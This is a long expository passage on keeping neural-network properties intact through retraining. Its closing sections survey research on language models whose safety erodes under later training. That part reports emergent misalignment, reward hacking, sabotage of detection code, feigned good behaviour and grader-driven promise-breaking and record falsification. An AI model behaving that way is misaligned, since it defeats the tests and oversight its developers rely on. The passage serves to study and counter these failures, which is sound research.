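Reusing the old algorithm did not work. For two similar inputs, the solver could choose values from opposite corners of their boxes, which made the outputs look very different. Repairing only the last layer then forced that layer to become almost constant. The new algorithm therefore also adjusts the limits. During training, it adds a penalty for the current counterexample and increases the penalty's weight while the violation lasts. A final repair stage fixes the remaining violations.

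This method still cannot achieve exact monotonicity. Even a single input has a box of possible values, so the solver can pick two of them and treat the results as outputs for two equal inputs. Francobaldi's thesis therefore allows the output to fall slightly, a tolerance that a network with constrained weight signs does not need. In tests on nine functions of the form x + α·sin(ωx), the models followed the curve where it rose and flattened out where it fell. They explained 91 to 99 per cent of the variation in the data.

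In their robustness experiment, Francobaldi and colleagues trained networks to recognise the handwritten digit zero, with a positive score meaning "zero". Changing every pixel by up to δ had to move the score by at most ε, for all possible images, not just those near the training data. As in a Lipschitz network, this limits how much the score can change but does not keep every answer the same. An image's answer is certain to be stable if its score is more than ε from 0. They compared these networks with ones trained using CROWN-IBP, a certified training method that targets robustness near the training images. The table gives the accuracies for δ = 0.1 on the first 1,000 test images, and average times over all the models trained.

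| Training | Unaltered images | Under attack | Proved | Training time | Time to run the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.60% | 66.80% | 0% | 136 s | 0.02 s, without proofs |
| CROWN-IBP | 99.60% | 99.30% | 99.00% | 14,138 s | 11.20 s |
| SMiLE | 95.87% | 92.17% | 90.57% | 7,717 s | 0.03 s |

SMiLE's proofs take almost no computation once training is over, but its accuracy is worse than it looks. Only about one digit in ten is a zero, so a network that always answered "not zero" would score about 90 per cent in all three accuracy columns, with a valid proof for every image. SMiLE does better at smaller values of δ, and at 0.01 it proved 97.57 per cent of the answers correct and stable.

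A third set of experiments limited how much a person's recorded race could affect predictions of reoffending, law school admission and local crime rates. SMiLE kept this effect within a proven limit and was more accurate than CertiFair, an earlier method for the same purpose. Leaving race out of the inputs is simpler and meets the requirement exactly. A network could still infer race from other inputs, which the requirement as written does not forbid.

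### Which properties fit into a design

Many requirements of the form "if the input satisfies P, the output must satisfy Q" can be guaranteed by design. If a program can test P and find an output that satisfies Q, a final step after the network can correct any violation. For example, property φ3 of ACAS Xu forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching. A final step could detect this situation from the five inputs and choose the best of the other advisories. Francobaldi lists several methods that build such a correction into the network itself, so that it is in place during training.

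An architecture can also guarantee symmetries. If a network should give the same output when an image is rotated by a quarter turn, an engineer can average the network's outputs over the image's four orientations. The average is the same for all four orientations, regardless of the network's weights. Training on rotated copies of the images encourages this symmetry but doesn't guarantee it.

A constraint built into a network's architecture applies even where it is wrong for the task. A digit classifier that must give the same answer when an image is rotated 180 degrees cannot tell a 6 from a 9. Francobaldi expects a constraint to improve accuracy when it is true of the task, especially if data are scarce, and to reduce accuracy when the data conflict with it. Machines wear out, so requiring that an estimate of a machine's remaining life never increase does not reduce accuracy. Past hiring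 decisions may be biased, and a model constrained not to copy that bias will match them less well.

Other requirements, such as "If the picture shows a runway, report a runway" and "If the request is harmful, refuse it", cannot be built in because testing P is the task that the network has to learn. Requirements about whole populations, such as equal approval rates for two groups, do not fit the form because they depend on who applies as well as on the model. SMiLE also currently accepts only inputs of a fixed size, so it does not handle texts of varying length.

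## Retraining a model that already has the property

Engineers retrain models to correct mistakes, cover new kinds of examples or adapt to changed conditions. The model may already have the desired property when retraining starts, but ordinary retraining runs the same gradient descent as first training on new data. The loss usually has no term for the property, and nothing keeps the weights near their old values.

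For example, suppose the output w·x must not exceed 1 for any input x of length at most 1. The largest possible output is the length of w, so the property holds exactly when ‖w‖ ≤ 1. An engineer has verified the weights (0.8, 0), which have length 0.8, and now trains on one new example, the input (0, 1) with the answer 0.9. Because the first input value is zero, the slope for w₁ is also zero, so training raises only w₂ and ends at (0.8, 0.9), which has length 1.20 and violates the property. The weights (0.4, 0.9) would have fitted the new example equally well and kept the property, since their length is 0.98.

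### Keeping the weights in a safe region

One remedy is to limit how far the weights may move. If u is the total update, then

‖w + u‖ ≤ ‖w‖ + ‖u‖ = 0.8 + ‖u‖

so any total update of length at most 0.2 keeps the property. Whenever a training step takes the weights out of this region, the computer moves them back to the nearest point inside it. The distance has to run from the verified weights and not from the previous step, because ten steps of 0.1 in the same direction add up to 1.

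With this limit, retraining preserves the property in the same sense as a verified compiler. The proof is complete before anyone chooses the new data, and it holds for any loss and any optimiser. It does not guarantee that the model will learn anything new, which depends on the size and shape of the region:

| Safe region | Where training ends | Answer to the new example (should be 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
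| All weights within 0.2 of (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| The box with w₁ from −0.8 to 0.8 and w₂ from −0.6 to 0.6 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 |
| All weights of length at most 1 | about (0.44, 0.9) | 0.9 |

The last region contains every weight setting that has the property, so it allows the most learning. In this example a single formula describes the region, but nobody has such a formula for a deep network.

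### Why deep networks leave little room

Changes in successive layers multiply. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight per layer, every weight is 1, and the output must not grow by more than 20 per cent. With one layer, the weight can rise by 20 per cent. With 20 layers, each weight can rise by only about 0.9 per cent, because 1.009²⁰ is about 1.2.

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) describe finding the largest safe region as intractable. They look instead for safe boxes, in which each weight has its own minimum and maximum. They check a box with interval bound propagation, using ranges for the weights where certified training uses ranges for the inputs. Here too the bounds loosen with depth, and ranges in the early layers widen the output most because they pass through all the later layers. In a deep enough network, the early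 layers are effectively frozen.

Their method enlarges the box by gradient steps, with a penalty when the computed worst case breaks the requirement, and then certifies the result. Engineers can then retrain with any method, as long as they clip each weight to its range. The boxes kept growing during the search, but the ones that allowed the best learning appeared early, because later growth went mostly to weights with little influence on the output. A sample of data from the next task helped much more than a bigger box. In a test with handwritten digits, the researchers used such a sample to choose which 82.5 per cent of the weights to freeze, and average accuracy on the second task rose from 20 to 73 per cent.

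The guarantee in these experiments concerns average accuracy on the old task, not local robustness. It also needs a safety margin, because the researchers estimate accuracy from a finite number N of examples. For a probability β of being wrong, the margin is

√(ln(1/β) / (2N))

which is about 1.5 percentage points for 10,000 examples and β = 0.01. For ResNet-18, and for text classifiers built on large pretrained models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues retrained only the last layer. This avoids the problem of loose bounds in deep networks but doesn't solve it.

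Similar regions can protect other properties. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) verifies a network using a range for each weight instead of an exact value, so the result stays valid as long as updates keep the weights within those ranges. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns how to act from rewards. It computes a range around each weight of a safe model and clips every later update to stay within those ranges. Every model within them meets the original task's safety requirement, but a new task may need its own requirements.

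### Certified continual learning

Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, let the weights move more freely and check the properties during retraining. Each verified property has a *certificate*, which gives a range of values for every unit in the network. If a layer's inputs lie within their ranges, its outputs must lie within theirs, and the property holds if the network's final outputs lie within their ranges. A computer can check each layer separately, which is much quicker than verifying the whole network again.

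The method uses the certificates in three ways. Before retraining, it draws a few random inputs that the property covers, labels them with the old network's answers and adds them to the new data. During training, it penalizes units for leaving their ranges on such inputs. After each pass through the data, it checks the certificates. If one has failed, it tries to verify the property from scratch, and if that fails too, it adjusts the network.

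The adjustment can be as simple as changing the constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum. Suppose a unit's output must lie between −1 and 3, but its weighted sum now runs from 0 to 3 and its constant is 1, so its output runs from 1 to 4. Any constant between −1 and 0 would bring the output back into range, and the method picks the middle, −0.5. If the weighted sum ran from 0 to 5, no constant would work, because the allowed range is only 4 wide. In that case, the method looks for a wider range that still implies the property, and drops the certificate if it finds none. The accompanying theorem therefore guarantees that the remaining certificates are valid, though the method may have dropped some.

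Pham and Sun tested four kinds of network. The ACAS Xu networks had property φ3, which forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" in certain situations. Pham and Sun then trained them on other situations in which that advisory is correct. The image networks learned five classes, had verified local robustness at 25 test images, and then learned five more classes using extra units. The census network predicts income, and the property was that changing a person's recorded gender must not change the prediction.

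| Networks | Verified properties | Kept by ordinary retraining | Kept with 20% of the old data | Kept by certified continual learning | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (42 networks) | 42 | 37 | 42 | 42 | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 25 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 46.9% | 74.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0 | 4 | 25 | 37.0% | 33.0% |
| Census | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 81.9% | 82.6% |

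Ordinary retraining kept 47 of the 102 properties, while certified continual learning kept them all with little extra training time. The verifier can fail to prove a true property, so some of the other 55 might still have held after ordinary retraining. But for the digits the loss is probably real, because an accuracy of 46.9 per cent is about what a network would get if it recognised only the five new digits, which make up nearly half of the test images.

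Most of the benefit came from the extra examples, which alone preserved 101 of the 102 properties. There were only five for each ACAS Xu network and ten per certificate for the others. They worked better than using a fifth of the old training data because they lie where the property applies, while old images rarely fall inside the tiny neighbourhoods of the 25 test images. Only one network needed the final adjustment, which lowered its accuracy from 86.2 to 85.2 per cent.

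Networks that kept their properties could still lose much of their accuracy. In another test, a network learned the digits two at a time. After four rounds of retraining, it was still provably robust at the original 25 images of zeros and ones, but its overall accuracy was 34.2 per cent and it recognised none of the digits from 2 to 7. Adding 20 per cent of the old data raised accuracy to 89.5 per cent, and the network stayed provably robust at all 25 images. On CIFAR-10, combining the method with old data gave an accuracy of only 33.8 per cent. Ordinary retraining with the old data reached 45.8 per cent but kept only 8 of the 25 properties. Pham and Sun accept that engineers may eventually have to start again with a new model. The method is also limited to networks that current verifiers can handle, because the first network must be verified.

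### Updates that improve the average

Most engineers compare model versions by their average scores, which can hide new errors. If an update corrects three answers out of ten and makes three correct ones wrong, accuracy stays the same. Researchers use the term *negative flip* for an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, applied this idea to robustness. They counted the images on which an attack failed against the old model but succeeded against the new one. They used seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench and treated replacing one classifier with a more robust one as an update. In these updates, 2.5 to 6.3 per cent of all test images lost their robustness, which is about 4 to 11 per cent of the images on which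 the old model had been robust. In one update, robust accuracy rose from 58.45 to 59.35 per cent because 7.2 per cent of the images gained robustness while 6.3 per cent lost it.

The seven classifiers have different designs and come from different research teams, so these figures describe replacing a model more than retraining one. Angioni and colleagues then fine-tuned each replacement to reduce the losses. Their method, RCAT, attacks each training image to get an altered image x′ and minimises

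γ·(loss at x′) + α·(distance from the replacement's original scores at x′) + β·(distance from the old model's scores at x′, if the old model is right there)

where γ, α and β add up to 1. The last term penalises the network for departing from the old model where the old model withstood the attack.

The improvement was small. In the ten CIFAR-10 updates with the most losses, the average share of images that lost robustness fell from 4.93 to 4.75 per cent, though it rose in three of the ten. Both averages have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, so the difference may be due to chance. In four updates of ImageNet classifiers, the average fell from 2.4 to 1.9 per cent. Angioni and colleagues also proved that learning with a constraint against such losses still converges to the best permitted model as the data grow. That result allows for a chosen level of loss and does not guarantee that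 any particular image stays robust.

Malware detectors have a similar problem, because developers must update them often to catch new malware. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, found that updated detectors missed as much as 3 to 6 per cent of malware that the previous version had caught, even with training methods meant to prevent forgetting. They added a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs, weighted more heavily where the old model was right. This roughly halved the share of malware newly missed, and in one case cut it from 3.40 to 1.19 per cent.

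The penalty can also make a detector slower to learn. On a second collection of apps, it reduced the losses from 2.92 to 1.75 per cent, but the share of all malware detected fell from 85.0 to 81.2 per cent. Ghiani and colleagues did not test whether the detectors could detect malware altered to evade them.

### Fine-tuning robust image networks

Angioni and colleagues fine-tuned robust replacements for image networks with an ordinary loss and the same penalty, but did not attack the training images, so the new objective left robustness out. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 15.1 points in the ten CIFAR-10 updates and 22.5 points in the four ImageNet updates, while accuracy on unaltered images rose by 4.6 and 3.1 points. In the worst CIFAR-10 case, 12 passes through the data cut robust accuracy from 59.35 to 15.95 per cent, although the task had not changed. Accuracy on unaltered images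 rose from 87.11 to 94.65 per cent, so testing on those images alone would have shown only an improvement.

Another network lost less robustness, starting with a robust accuracy of 63.3 per cent and staying at or above 57 per cent in every update. Fine-tuning with RCAT, which includes attacks in the training, lowered robust accuracy by only 0.29 points on average for CIFAR-10 and raised it for ImageNet. Robustness can survive fine-tuning, but it survives much more reliably if the engineer keeps training for it.

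Fine-tuning for a different task may add difficulties. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that a network learns relatively robust features in pretraining, then picks up non-robust ones as it fits the new task. To test this, the study measured robustness throughout fine-tuning, across 231 models, seven fine-tuning methods and six data sets. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) still calls keeping pretrained models robust during fine-tuning an open challenge.

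Freezing the pretrained layers and training only a new last layer keeps the features as stable as before, but the output may become less stable. Suppose no allowed change to an image moves the feature vector z by more than 0.1. If the last layer computes v·z, the output can move by up to 0.1 times the length of v, which is 0.2 if v has length 2 and 1 if v has length 10. The engineer can easily compute how long v can safely be and limit its length during training. This works only if someone has proved the limit on how far the features can move, which is difficult for large networks.

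### When a copy deserves the same trust

Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, use formal logic to examine the problem. They count one model as a copy of another if it results from changing either the training data or the learning algorithm. In their example, a bank that uses a model to score loan applicants trains a second model on the same data with different settings, and retrains the original on data from a local branch. The bank wants to know whether its trust in the first model extends to the other two.

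Their logic handles statements such as "for a married woman aged 27, the model gives a probability of 0.6 that the loan is approved". They define four grades of copy, called justifiably, equally, weakly and almost trustworthy, according to how many of the original's outputs the copy preserves and how similar the outputs are. Grading a copy requires comparing the two models' outputs on particular cases, so it happens after retraining. The method does not predict a copy's grade from the new data or settings.

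Ceragioli and Primiero also cite an earlier result by Angius and Primiero about inexact copies, which lack some of the original's properties. An inexact copy violates every safety property (a requirement that something bad never happens) that the original violates, and it may also violate ones that the original satisfies. CompCert's theorem works in the opposite direction, because it rules out new kinds of bad behaviour in the compiled code. A retrained network may fit neither pattern, because retraining can both remove old faults and add new ones, as it did in the image classifiers that both gained and lost robustness.

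Repeated copying adds another difficulty. Ceragioli and Primiero study when a trustworthy copy of a trustworthy copy is still a trustworthy copy of the original. Similarity generally weakens with each copy. If each retraining may change a probability by up to 0.05, four in a row may change it by up to 0.2. A bank that compares each model only with the previous one could approve every update and still end up with a model very different from the one it first examined.

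## Safety behaviour of language models under later training

A language model goes through several rounds of training before anyone uses it, and often more afterwards. Developers want the finished model to be honest, refuse to help with serious harm, and do what its users and developers intend rather than whatever earns a high score. A model can behave this way after one round and stop after the next. The loss function in the later round usually has no term that protects the behaviour, as with the image networks that lost their robustness.

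### From predicting text to earning a score

*Pre-training* teaches a network to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. The result, a *base model*, can continue almost any text but has not learned to act as an assistant. *Instruction tuning*, a form of supervised fine-tuning, trains the base model on requests paired with good answers, some of which are refusals. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own answers, a *grader* scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. The grader can be a program that tests code, or a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer.

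Lambert (2026) reports in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that, on balance, RL now takes more computation than pre-training. The developers of Beam, a recent model, pre-trained it on 6,144 processors for less than four weeks, then ran RL on about 10,500 processors for four weeks. During RL, the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Developers also repeat training stages. DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model from January 2025, went through fine-tuning, RL, more fine-tuning and more RL. For some newer models, developers train several specialist models and then train the final model to imitate them.

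No theorem like CompCert's covers any of these stages. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project notes that developers still lack a concise theory that predicts the outcome of a given training configuration.

### Refusals weakened by harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that later training can weaken safety behaviour even when the data are ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers. They fine-tuned two leading models of the time, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on such data. They tested each model on 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 scored every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

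Both models became noticeably less safe after fine-tuning on data meant only to make them more useful. The damage was smaller than with data chosen to cause harm. These models are now old, and the test used only one answer to each instruction, so the results give little evidence of how often a model would fail if asked repeatedly.

Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training it to be more helpful may work directly against refusing. A model with two weights shows how the second could happen. Suppose its probability of refusing a request is

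1 / (1 + e^(−(a·h + b)))

where h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. With a = 4 and b = −2, the model refuses 88 per cent of harmful requests and 12 per cent of harmless ones. An engineer now trains it on harmless requests, all with helpful answers. Since h is always 0, the slope for a is zero and only b changes. When b reaches −5, the model refuses fewer than 1 per cent of harmless requests, which is an improvement, but it also refuses only 27 per cent of harmful ones.

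The training data contained nothing harmful, so inspecting it would not have revealed the problem. Adding harmful requests paired with refusals would have raised *a* while *b* fell. Pham and Sun's method for small networks similarly added the old network's answers to the new data. A large language model has many more ways to separate the two kinds of request, and how much the two kinds share inside the network has to be measured.

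### Narrow training with broad effects

Later training can weaken the refusals that safety training added. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow task could also produce kinds of bad behaviour that the data did not contain. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Some gave malicious advice, for example, or said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

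In a control experiment, the requests explained that the flawed code was for a computer security class, and the broad effect disappeared, although the code was just as flawed. What the model learned therefore depended on what the answers implied about whoever gave them. Flawed code suggests carelessness or malice when it answers an ordinary request, but not when the user asked for it for a class.

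In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for causes of emergent misalignment in the training run, the original model and the data. They varied the learning schedule to look for another solution to the same narrow task with an equally low loss and better behaviour elsewhere, but found no strong example. One may still exist, but the result suggests that rerunning the fine-tuning with a different schedule is not a dependable remedy.

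They also recorded the original models' internal activity on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning. This activity partly predicted which questions would get misaligned answers afterwards. The fine-tuning shifted internal activity in similar directions on training and test questions, as one would expect if it had changed something general. Developers might use such measurements to decide what to test, but the measurements can't guarantee how a model will behave after fine-tuning.

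Developers would not normally train a model on flawed code, but RL can reward bad behaviour by accident. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading, such as by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pre-trained model information about such tricks and trained it with RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat on the tasks, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and feign good behaviour. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

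The researchers then applied ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in tasks where it acted as an agent, so a developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the training had worked. More varied safety training was more effective. The experiment does not show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers told the model about the tricks and chose tasks where the tricks would work.

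### A pull towards pre-training

Safety behaviour may be fragile because alignment training uses far less data than pre-training. According to *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), a model that is trained further therefore tends to keep more of what it learned in pre-training than of what it learned in alignment training, which the paper calls *elasticity*.

The argument rests on treating a language model as a method of compressing text. A model that gives a text the probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so the better it predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs. A text with a probability of 1/8, for example, takes three bits. According to the theory, when new training disturbs the model, its compression of an earlier data set changes by an amount inversely related to that data set's size. If the change were exactly inversely proportional to size and the pre-training data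 were 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, compression of the alignment data would worsen 1,000 times as much as compression of the pre-training data.

In the experiments, further training weakened the aligned behaviour quickly at first, then more slowly as the models approached their pre-trained state. The effect grew with model size and the amount of pre-training data, which is worrying because both have increased since. But the theory depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and the researchers did not test elasticity across the whole course of pre-training and alignment. They also did not determine how much data it takes for the effect to appear.

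Elasticity is a plausible explanation for weakened refusals. It explains the flawed-code experiment less well, because giving a different reason for the request removed the effect even though the amount of data stayed the same. It also doesn't explain why a tendency would strengthen as RL continues.

### Measuring reward-seeking during one training run

One such tendency is *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and acts accordingly. This need not involve cheating. If the grader rewards honest answers, a reward-seeking model gives the same outputs as a model that is honest because its developers want honesty. The training loss is the same for both models, just as it was for (1, 1) and (4, −2) in the two-weight example.

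*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs about the grader. It does not do this through the prompt, because capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test. Reading a model's written reasoning is also not enough to detect reward-seeking. In tests of two versions of OpenAI's o3, the reasoning mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of cases, while the final action served the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

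Their method fine-tunes two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. None of the documents describes how AI models behave, so the copies cannot just imitate an example. Both then do ordinary coding tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses the style:

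gap = logit(rate when the grader wants it and users do not) − logit(rate when users want it and the grader does not)

Here logit(R) = ln(R/(1 − R)). The logit scale keeps the gap from shrinking merely because a rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than it follows the users.

Each set of documents needs to describe two opposing preferences. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models sometimes inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's favourite style might have been trying to please its users rather than the grader.

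To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's existing leaning towards graders. If the method itself is biased towards graders, however, its absolute scores are less reliable than changes in score between versions of a model.

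The main experiment measured such changes across four checkpoints (saved versions) from an o3 training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint in 36 ways, covering three coding styles, every pair among four parties and both directions of conflict. The fourth party, a fictional EU law, served as a control. Averaged over 14 kinds of task, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoint against all three other parties. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests, but results were mixed in the other two.

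The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and it can finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

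The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87 per cent before it saw any documents, so the documents did not make it much less honest. They showed that it could behave honestly 91 per cent of the time if the grader seemed to reward honesty. The grader's preference mattered much less at the early checkpoint, where both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because they drew attention to honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify records, gave the same pattern.

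Reward hacking appears to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. For one coding style, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to hack its rewards. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose only from 2 to 15 points.

All the o3 results come from one training run, and another run might have developed differently because models can vary a lot with the seed. The results also describe checkpoints without safety training, not the model OpenAI released. But they show that a checkpoint that passes an honesty test may have learned something that makes its honesty depend on the grader.

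### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make traits more or less common during RL. The framework is meant to help developers identify and address the pressures that spread misaligned traits. Experiments with different RL pipelines and models supported it. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, used a simpler mathematical model to propose that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely.

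An example shows how selection could do this. Suppose a model reasons about the grader in 1 per cent of its attempts, and that these attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time while the others succeed 40 per cent of the time. After each round, the developer trains the model to imitate only the successful attempts. The odds of reasoning about the grader start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 60/40 = 1.5 per round. After 12 rounds, the model reasons about the grader in more than half of its attempts.

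The advantage may not last that long. Suppose five rounds of practice on a task bring both kinds of attempt to 90 per cent success. If all training uses one task, selection stops after five rounds, with reasoning about the grader in about 7 per cent of attempts. If the developer instead spreads 50 rounds over ten tasks, taking them in turn, skill on each task must be learned separately, but the habit of thinking about the grader carries over to all of them. No task gets its fifth round until round 41, and by then the habit appears in almost every attempt.

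*Physics of RL* presents a model in which skills and habits can each transfer partly between tasks. If reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skill, training on a greater variety of tasks leads to more reward-seeking. A habit that is rarer at the start needs more variety to take over, and the relation between its initial frequency and the variety needed is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales.

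The post lists unrealistic assumptions in its model. For example, it assumes that every attempt either involves reward-seeking or does not, and that ordinary improvement at the task does not help the attempts that involve reward-seeking. A reader's comment adds that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks, so training on varied tasks can spread useful abilities in the same way. Another comment suggests that thinking about the grader has a drawback, which may outweigh its benefit if the model still needs the ordinary skill. Whether training favours reward-seeking depends on how large its advantage is and how well it transfers, and researchers can measure both in small experiments.

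Training on more varied examples normally helps when a model has learned the wrong rule, if that rule scores poorly on the added examples. But a reward-seeking model that can predict what the grader rewards will score well on those examples too, so training has nothing to correct. The varied safety training that helped in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments may therefore work less well on such a model.

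### Attempts to make good behaviour last

The control experiment with the security class suggests one remedy. In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, and leave this out when people use the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues added one line to the prompt saying that reward hacking was allowed. The model still almost always exploited the graders, but its misaligned behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Cheating was no longer disobedient, so learning to cheat was less likely to make the model disobedient in general.

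Inoculation did not stop the cheating itself, and to use it developers have to know which behaviour to allow. Højmark and colleagues call it a partial remedy and cite later work in which inoculated models still generalised in undesirable ways. Its effect also depends on what the model infers from a sentence, which nobody can calculate in advance.

Steering during training follows a similar idea but changes the network's internal values directly. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found directions in these values that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. They pushed the values towards the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, then removed the push afterwards. In the refusal example, this amounts to subtracting 3 from a·h + b during training. The model then already answers nearly all harmless requests, so the loss is low and b hardly moves. Once the 3 is restored,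 the model again refuses 88 per cent of harmful requests.

In their experiments with two small models, steering limited the unwanted traits with little loss of general ability. In the refusal example, however, the model still refuses 12 per cent of harmless requests after training, because steering blocked the useful change along with the harmful one. Steering can also conflict with the reward. According to Højmark and colleagues, when Anthropic steered its model Claude Fable 5 away from the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. RL strengthens whatever raises the reward, so further training might counteract the steering.

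Another approach is to instil the desired behaviour during pre-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training stages narrowed the difference but did not eliminate it. This is direct evidence that a desirable trait can outlast further training, though the models were small and did not go through RL comparable to that which now dominates the largest training runs.

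Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explains why the starting point might matter so much. In its account, pre-training and early fine-tuning give the model certain tendencies before heavy RL begins, and RL then has "rich-get-richer" dynamics, so tendencies that are common at the start tend to become more common. In the previous section's example, suppose better pre-training data cut the initial share of reasoning about the grader from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. With one task, the share would end below 0.1 per cent instead of at 7 per cent. With ten tasks, reasoning about the grader would still take over, but after 23 rounds instead of 12. A good start helps, but it may only delay the change if RL keeps rewarding that reasoning.

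Developers can also use RL to train the behaviour they want. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that using RL to reward traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction in realistic scenarios improved models' results on several alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Beneficial Trait RL*. They used their own scenarios because OpenAI had not published its data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step. The traits improved even in subject areas left out of the training, and the model did better on general alignment tests. Asking it to play a harmful character also became less effective at making it behave badly.

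Results for two other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for these newer models, which also had less room to improve. Success with one model is therefore weak evidence that the training will work on the next. It is also unclear how much of the improvement was reward-seeking. A model could score well on many of the same tests by learning to recognise scenarios about truthfulness and give graders what they look for. A contrastive measurement before and after the training would help to settle this.

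Bad traits can also persist through later training. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that their model was still misaligned when acting as an agent after safety training. Experiments by Chang and colleagues also suggest that the effects of earlier training persist, since the prompts that defeated a model after identical safety training still depended strongly on its pre-training run. Later training can therefore remove desired traits or leave unwanted ones in place, and developers currently find out which has happened by testing the model.

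### Why there is no formula to verify

Tests are the only option partly because nobody has agreed on what to prove. Defining local robustness requires a distance and a limit, and defining classification robustness also requires a correct label. A rule about refusals would have the familiar form P(x) → Q(f(x)), where P means "this is a request for help with serious harm" and Q means "the answer gives no such help", but neither P nor Q has an exact definition. The same question about a poison may come from a murderer or a worried parent, and a partial answer may be harmless alone but dangerous when combined with others.

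Letting a model judge whether an answer breaks the rule would make the rule exact. Qi and colleagues in effect did this when they used GPT-4 to score answers to 330 instructions against the usage policies. "GPT-4 never gives an answer the highest harmfulness score" is a precise statement about GPT-4 and the model being scored. Even a proof that it holds for every request would depend on GPT-4's judgement, including any mistakes. Those mistakes would matter more if a model were trained to satisfy the same judge, because RL favours answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

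Honesty is even harder to define by outputs, because a false statement can be an honest mistake and a true one can mislead. To judge whether a statement is dishonest, researchers must compare it with what the model represents as true, which they can so far only partly read from the network's internal values.

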